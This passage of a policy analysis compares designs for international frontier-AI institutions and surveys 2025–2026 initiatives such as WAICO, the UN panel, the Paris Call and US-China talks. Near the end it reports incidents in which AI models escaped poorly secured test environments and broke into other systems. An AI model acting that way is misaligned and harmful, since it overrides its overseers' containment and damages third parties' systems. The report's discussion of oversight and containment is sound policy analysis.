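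An IAEA for AI may not be much more realistic than a laboratory. Hatz reviewed 43 works comparing AI with nuclear technology and found many doubts about the model. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, inspectors can track uranium more easily than software, and no event has yet united governments on the dangers of AI as Hiroshima did on nuclear weapons. But one study in the review argues that inspectors could manage if they concentrated on chips.

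Inspection requires less of rival governments than a joint frontier project, because each could keep its own models. That makes it the better first aim for anyone who wants the United States and China to limit the most dangerous AI. It is less certain that work on a CERN for AI hinders that aim. The Europeans who want a public laboratory and the people who want a treaty on catastrophic risks are largely different groups with different sources of money, so abandoning the laboratory might not make the treaty more likely.

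### An American-led alliance

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and Western companies to build frontier AI, abandoning the aim of including rivals. Its members might include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, some EU countries, and companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them.

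The American government would inform and consult its allies, but they would not vote, and it would make the final decisions. The allies would still have some influence, because they could withdraw and because the project would need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter aircraft programme, which the United States leads and whose partners get different levels of access depending on what they contribute.

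The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system, although Turkey had helped pay for the aircraft and made parts for it. An ally in the AI partnership could also be removed. It would have even less protection than Russia has at ITER, and could lose more.

China would be outside the alliance, but Belfield thinks it would have less to fear from an alliance than from a purely American project. The United States could not easily plan a surprise attack in secret if it had to persuade its allies first. The partners would also need to tell one another when a large training run was about to begin and what the safety tests had found, and they could share some of this with China. Agreements with adversaries are the last of the plan's five stages.

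This may not reassure China much. The members would control the supply of advanced chips and could deny them to China, which would see a group of American allies, including Taiwan, trying to build decisive technology without it. Belfield says that a state in that position could accept American dominance, seek an agreement or turn to threats. He also considers the alliance harder to achieve than a private or purely national project, but safer and more legitimate.

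### A consortium with weighted votes

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the think tank Forethought, draws on a commercial precedent. States founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought reasons that people will probably use AGI mostly for commercial purposes, so a body that sold a service may be a better guide than a physics laboratory or a weapons programme.

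In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the philosopher MacAskill (2026) proposes a design that he presents as work in progress. A small group of democracies would found the project and ban frontier training outside it. Each country's votes would depend on its share of the project, and the United States would hold 52%. MacAskill thinks most of the benefit would come from a monopoly on AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

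Weighted votes solve one of CERN's problems, since the United States would hardly pay the largest share of a frontier project in return for one vote among many. They also avoid ITER's problem, because no small shareholder could block the budget. But a country with 52% of the votes could win any decision that needed only a simple majority. To limit American power, the laboratory would have to require larger majorities for important decisions and divide control of the computers and model weights among its members, which is also part of the design.

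A reader who commented on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suspected that a multilateral project could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might rule out such a project. Dividing control of the model weights among members can prevent one member from misusing a model, but it makes the spread harder to stop because spies have more places to look.

Rivals would fare slightly better in a consortium of shareholders than in the alliance. The consortium could later sell China a stake that carried a claim on the profits and some votes, but no veto. China might still refuse to join a project that the United States could control on its own. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat, in which the United States was the largest shareholder, and in 1971 it founded a rival satellite organisation, Intersputnik, with its allies.

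## Which states have joined international AI initiatives in 2025 and 2026

Rival powers have begun to form separate groups on AI, as they did earlier in satellite communications. In July 2026 China founded an intergovernmental AI organisation with Russia as a member. In November France brought together several AI companies and a group of mostly Western governments to support a declaration on AI safety. None of the nine governments that signed it was among the Chinese organisation's first 37 members.

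Apart from the EU's own projects, the main initiatives of these two years are organisations, declarations and talks, and none would build a shared laboratory. They are still relevant, because a government that won't sign a declaration alongside a rival is unlikely to share a frontier model with it. Signing doesn't show that a government would share a model, though, because a declaration requires very little of it. The table is current as of early December 2026.

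| Initiative | What it is | Who takes part | Position of the US and China | Position of Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Organisation for training, standards and technical cooperation, still being set up | 38 founding members | China is the host; the US is absent | Founding member |
| UN scientific panel | Experts who review research | 40 people serving as individuals | China voted for the panel's members, the US against | Voted for the panel's members |
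| Guterres's framework | Proposal for managing AI risks under independent oversight | Addressed to all countries | No agreement yet | No agreement yet |
| Paris Call | Declaration of voluntary commitments | Nine governments and nine companies | Neither signed | Did not sign |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed agreement on principles | Britain will seek it through the G20 | Both belong to the G20 | Belongs to the G20 |
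| US-China dialogue | Talks, with a channel for reporting incidents | The two governments | Both take part | Not a party |

### China's organisation and Russia's seat in it

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. No country formally announced that it would join until the following summer, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of Vladimir Putin's executive office, signed for Russia, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

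SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, gives the fullest list of WAICO's members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. It counts 16 members in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The members include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa, but no EU country. Only two of ITER's seven members, China and Russia, are on the list.

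WAICO's Council makes decisions, and its secretariat carries them out. Any state can join, and the Council can admit others as observers. WAICO's priorities are to train people in developing countries, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists common technical standards and support for open-source software.

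Joint research is also among the aims, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026). But they don't include a shared laboratory or computing centre, or the power to inspect anyone's models. WAICO is therefore closer to a development agency with a role in setting standards than to CERN or the IAEA.

Russia and Belarus are founding members of WAICO, though Russia was never a member of CERN. Serbia is the only CERN Member State on SESEC's list, and it was one of the six states that abstained when the CERN Council voted to end its agreements with Russia and Belarus. WAICO shows that Russia can still find partners for an international technology body, mostly among governments that had not cut scientific ties with it.

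WAICO's membership resembles that of JINR, the institute in Dubna, more than CERN's. China is far ahead of most other members in AI, much as the Soviet Union dominated JINR. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and asks whether members will have a real say or will mostly adopt Chinese standards.

But the EU's plans and the American-led designs would exclude most of these countries, or let them use AI without a part in shaping it. A government in Lesotho or Laos may reasonably prefer training from China to waiting for admission to a Western initiative. WAICO membership also doesn't oblige a country to choose sides. Kenya is a founding member, and in 2024 it joined the United States and Britain in founding a network of government AI safety institutes.

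The organisation was not yet fully operating in November 2026. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first of the founding members, by then 38, to do so. China's foreign ministry said it would keep working to make the organisation operational and invited more countries to join.

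### The United Nations' panel and a one-year deadline

The United Nations already includes the United States, China and Russia, so it does not have to decide whom to admit. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve as individuals, not as government delegates. They review existing research and report each year without recommending policies. The panel resembles the body that Frazier prefers to a laboratory.

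The UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 in February 2026 to approve the members of its AI panel, according to an Associated Press report that month. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Russia and China voted in favour. An American diplomat said the panel exceeded the UN's mandate.

The United States opposes a panel of reviewers, so it would be very unlikely to pay for a UN laboratory. But its objection seems to be at least partly to the UN itself, since the same administration agreed to hold AI talks with China seven months later. A new administration could also take a different view.

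UN Secretary-General António Guterres has supported several initiatives at once. He attended the founding of WAICO, which Caixin Global (2026) describes as operating outside the UN system, and called it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese proposal. He also said there that every nation needed "a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

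On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Independent oversight would back the framework, which makes his proposal more like the IAEA than CERN. The deadline is ambitious, given that the IAEA's statute took effect in July 1957, more than three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

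If an AI inspectorate depended on the UN Security Council to punish violations, the United States, China and Russia could each veto action against themselves.

### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the talks that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 50 people joined by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

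The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Press reports counted ten companies and only six countries, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc names the tenth company as Japan's Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch government's list.

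The declaration mainly concerns safety standards. Signatories promise a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, especially from cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. Developers commit to being able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both governments and companies agree to share warnings about serious incidents.

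One part would involve shared research. The signatories agree to publish their test findings in a standard format, except for sensitive ones, and to create a public repository that could hold testing methods, benchmarks and results. Chatham House's proposed laboratory would produce much the same things. A repository costs far less and has no staff or machines to argue over, but someone else has to do the research.

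Under the declaration, developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them much discretion. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. The signatories saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" but did not create an institution.

The Paris Call has no procedure for suspending a signatory and hardly needs one, because a government that broke its promises would lose no money, equipment or access to a model. This makes the declaration easy to join and almost immune to the kind of crisis CERN had over Russia, but it also gives signatories little incentive to keep their promises.

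After the Paris meeting, the British government planned to raise international rules for AI with a wider group, the G20, which it will chair in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

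The compact would be an agreement on principles, not a laboratory or an inspecting body, but the G20 is an interesting place to seek one because it includes all seven members of ITER. The G20 works by consensus, so Russia would have to agree, as would the United States and China. Britain signed the Paris Call and, if the reported count is right, voted to end CERN's agreement with Russia. It would have to negotiate with the Russian government to get a compact for the whole group. If it settled for a smaller group of willing countries, it might end up with roughly those that had already signed in Paris.

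### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have so far preferred to deal with each other directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel would let each government warn the other or ask for an explanation without giving up its own models or secrets.

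Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

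These talks are the best recent evidence that the two governments will discuss the dangers of AI at the highest level, but much weaker evidence that they would set up a joint laboratory, which neither is reported to have proposed in Shenzhen. If they can't agree on a single written sentence about military AI, they would struggle to agree on rules for votes, costs, secrets and the ownership of a model.

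A vague statement at a summit can eventually lead to a laboratory, as it did with ITER. But the ITER treaty came 21 years after the summit, which would be far too long for frontier AI.

### Chips, travel and access to models

While the United States and China talk, both governments restrict what a shared laboratory would need. The United States has controlled the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed which chips it allows. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

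The controls seem to have helped keep China behind in computing power. In November 2026 Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. Epoch AI explains in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

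A joint laboratory could give China access to American chips. That is a good reason for China to want one and for American officials to refuse, since American export controls are meant to deny China that access. The controls would also affect voting if votes depended on how much compute each member contributed. China would then start with a small share, partly because the United States had limited its supply of chips.

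Putting the laboratory in a neutral country would only partly solve the problem. The United States could still block the export of American chips to a site where Chinese researchers would use them, as it once blocked some of CERN's equipment for Serpukhov.

China and the United States have also restricted researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities worried that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that American officials might detain them. In September 2025, NASA stopped Chinese citizens with US visas from using its buildings and networks.

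NASA's decision shows how the United States treats Chinese scientists in a field with military uses, though it does not concern AI. A laboratory for frontier AI would seek the scientists China most wants to keep at home, and would ask the United States to give them access to technology more sensitive than most of NASA's.

Even close allies of the United States can lose access to American models. On 11 October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block that had kept American companies from giving the British government's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners and had not attacked anyone or broken a treaty.

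An international safety laboratory without models of its own would run the same risk, and would be in a weaker position than the British institute if some of its staff came from China. It would need a binding promise of access from the United States, which has not given one in any of the initiatives described here.

### What the calls for a new institution ask for

Several groups called for new institutions in 2026, but their proposals mostly concern safety standards rather than shared research. In September, more than 20 leaders, including figures from Finland and Norway, urged governments to require safety testing, share incident reports and consider a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Finland and Norway signed the Paris Call seven weeks later, but it did not make testing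 compulsory everywhere or set up the institution.

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter about AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. They wanted an international body to set standards for containing such systems and to keep a register of serious incidents, which should eventually become public. Developers would at first have to isolate the most advanced models from outside networks and accept independent oversight.

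The scientists wrote after several incidents in which models had escaped poorly secured test environments and broken into other systems. They argued that voluntary promises were not enough. A month earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had made voluntary promises to the American government in an accord signed at the White House, which had no formal means of enforcement. Google and Meta signed that accord but did not sign the Paris Call.

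Not everyone agreed the world needed a new body. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and saw the incidents mainly as engineering failures. If LeCun is right, ordinary security rules might suffice, though someone would still have to enforce them on companies that cut corners.

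OpenAI had called for a new institution in June, and by September it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry-run standards body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July had asked the United States to create an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He proposed basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers and investment firms regulate themselves, according to Geo News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

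Such a body could probably start sooner than one that needs a treaty, because the companies already have the models and the money. Its independence is more doubtful, since industry would pay for most of it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Governments in Europe or China would also have little reason to trust American companies' tests of their own products.

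Enforcement and research overlap somewhat, however. Hassabis wanted the testing body to have first-rate scientists and a lot of compute, which is much of what a safety laboratory would need. An international inspectorate would need them too, because its staff would have to keep inventing tests for new models. Hinton and Bengio evidently see no conflict between the two, since they also signed the 2025 manifesto for a European research centre. Governments that agreed on a common testing body might therefore end up with a modest shared laboratory without setting out to create a CERN for AI.

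CERN is not prominent in this diplomacy. The Paris Call refers to five earlier efforts, including a G7 process that began in Hiroshima, safety commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul, and a meeting of the UN Security Council, but it does not mention CERN. In early 2025, Hassabis advocated a "CERN for AGI" and a body like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects. In July 2026, he proposed an American regulator, which no other country would have to join.
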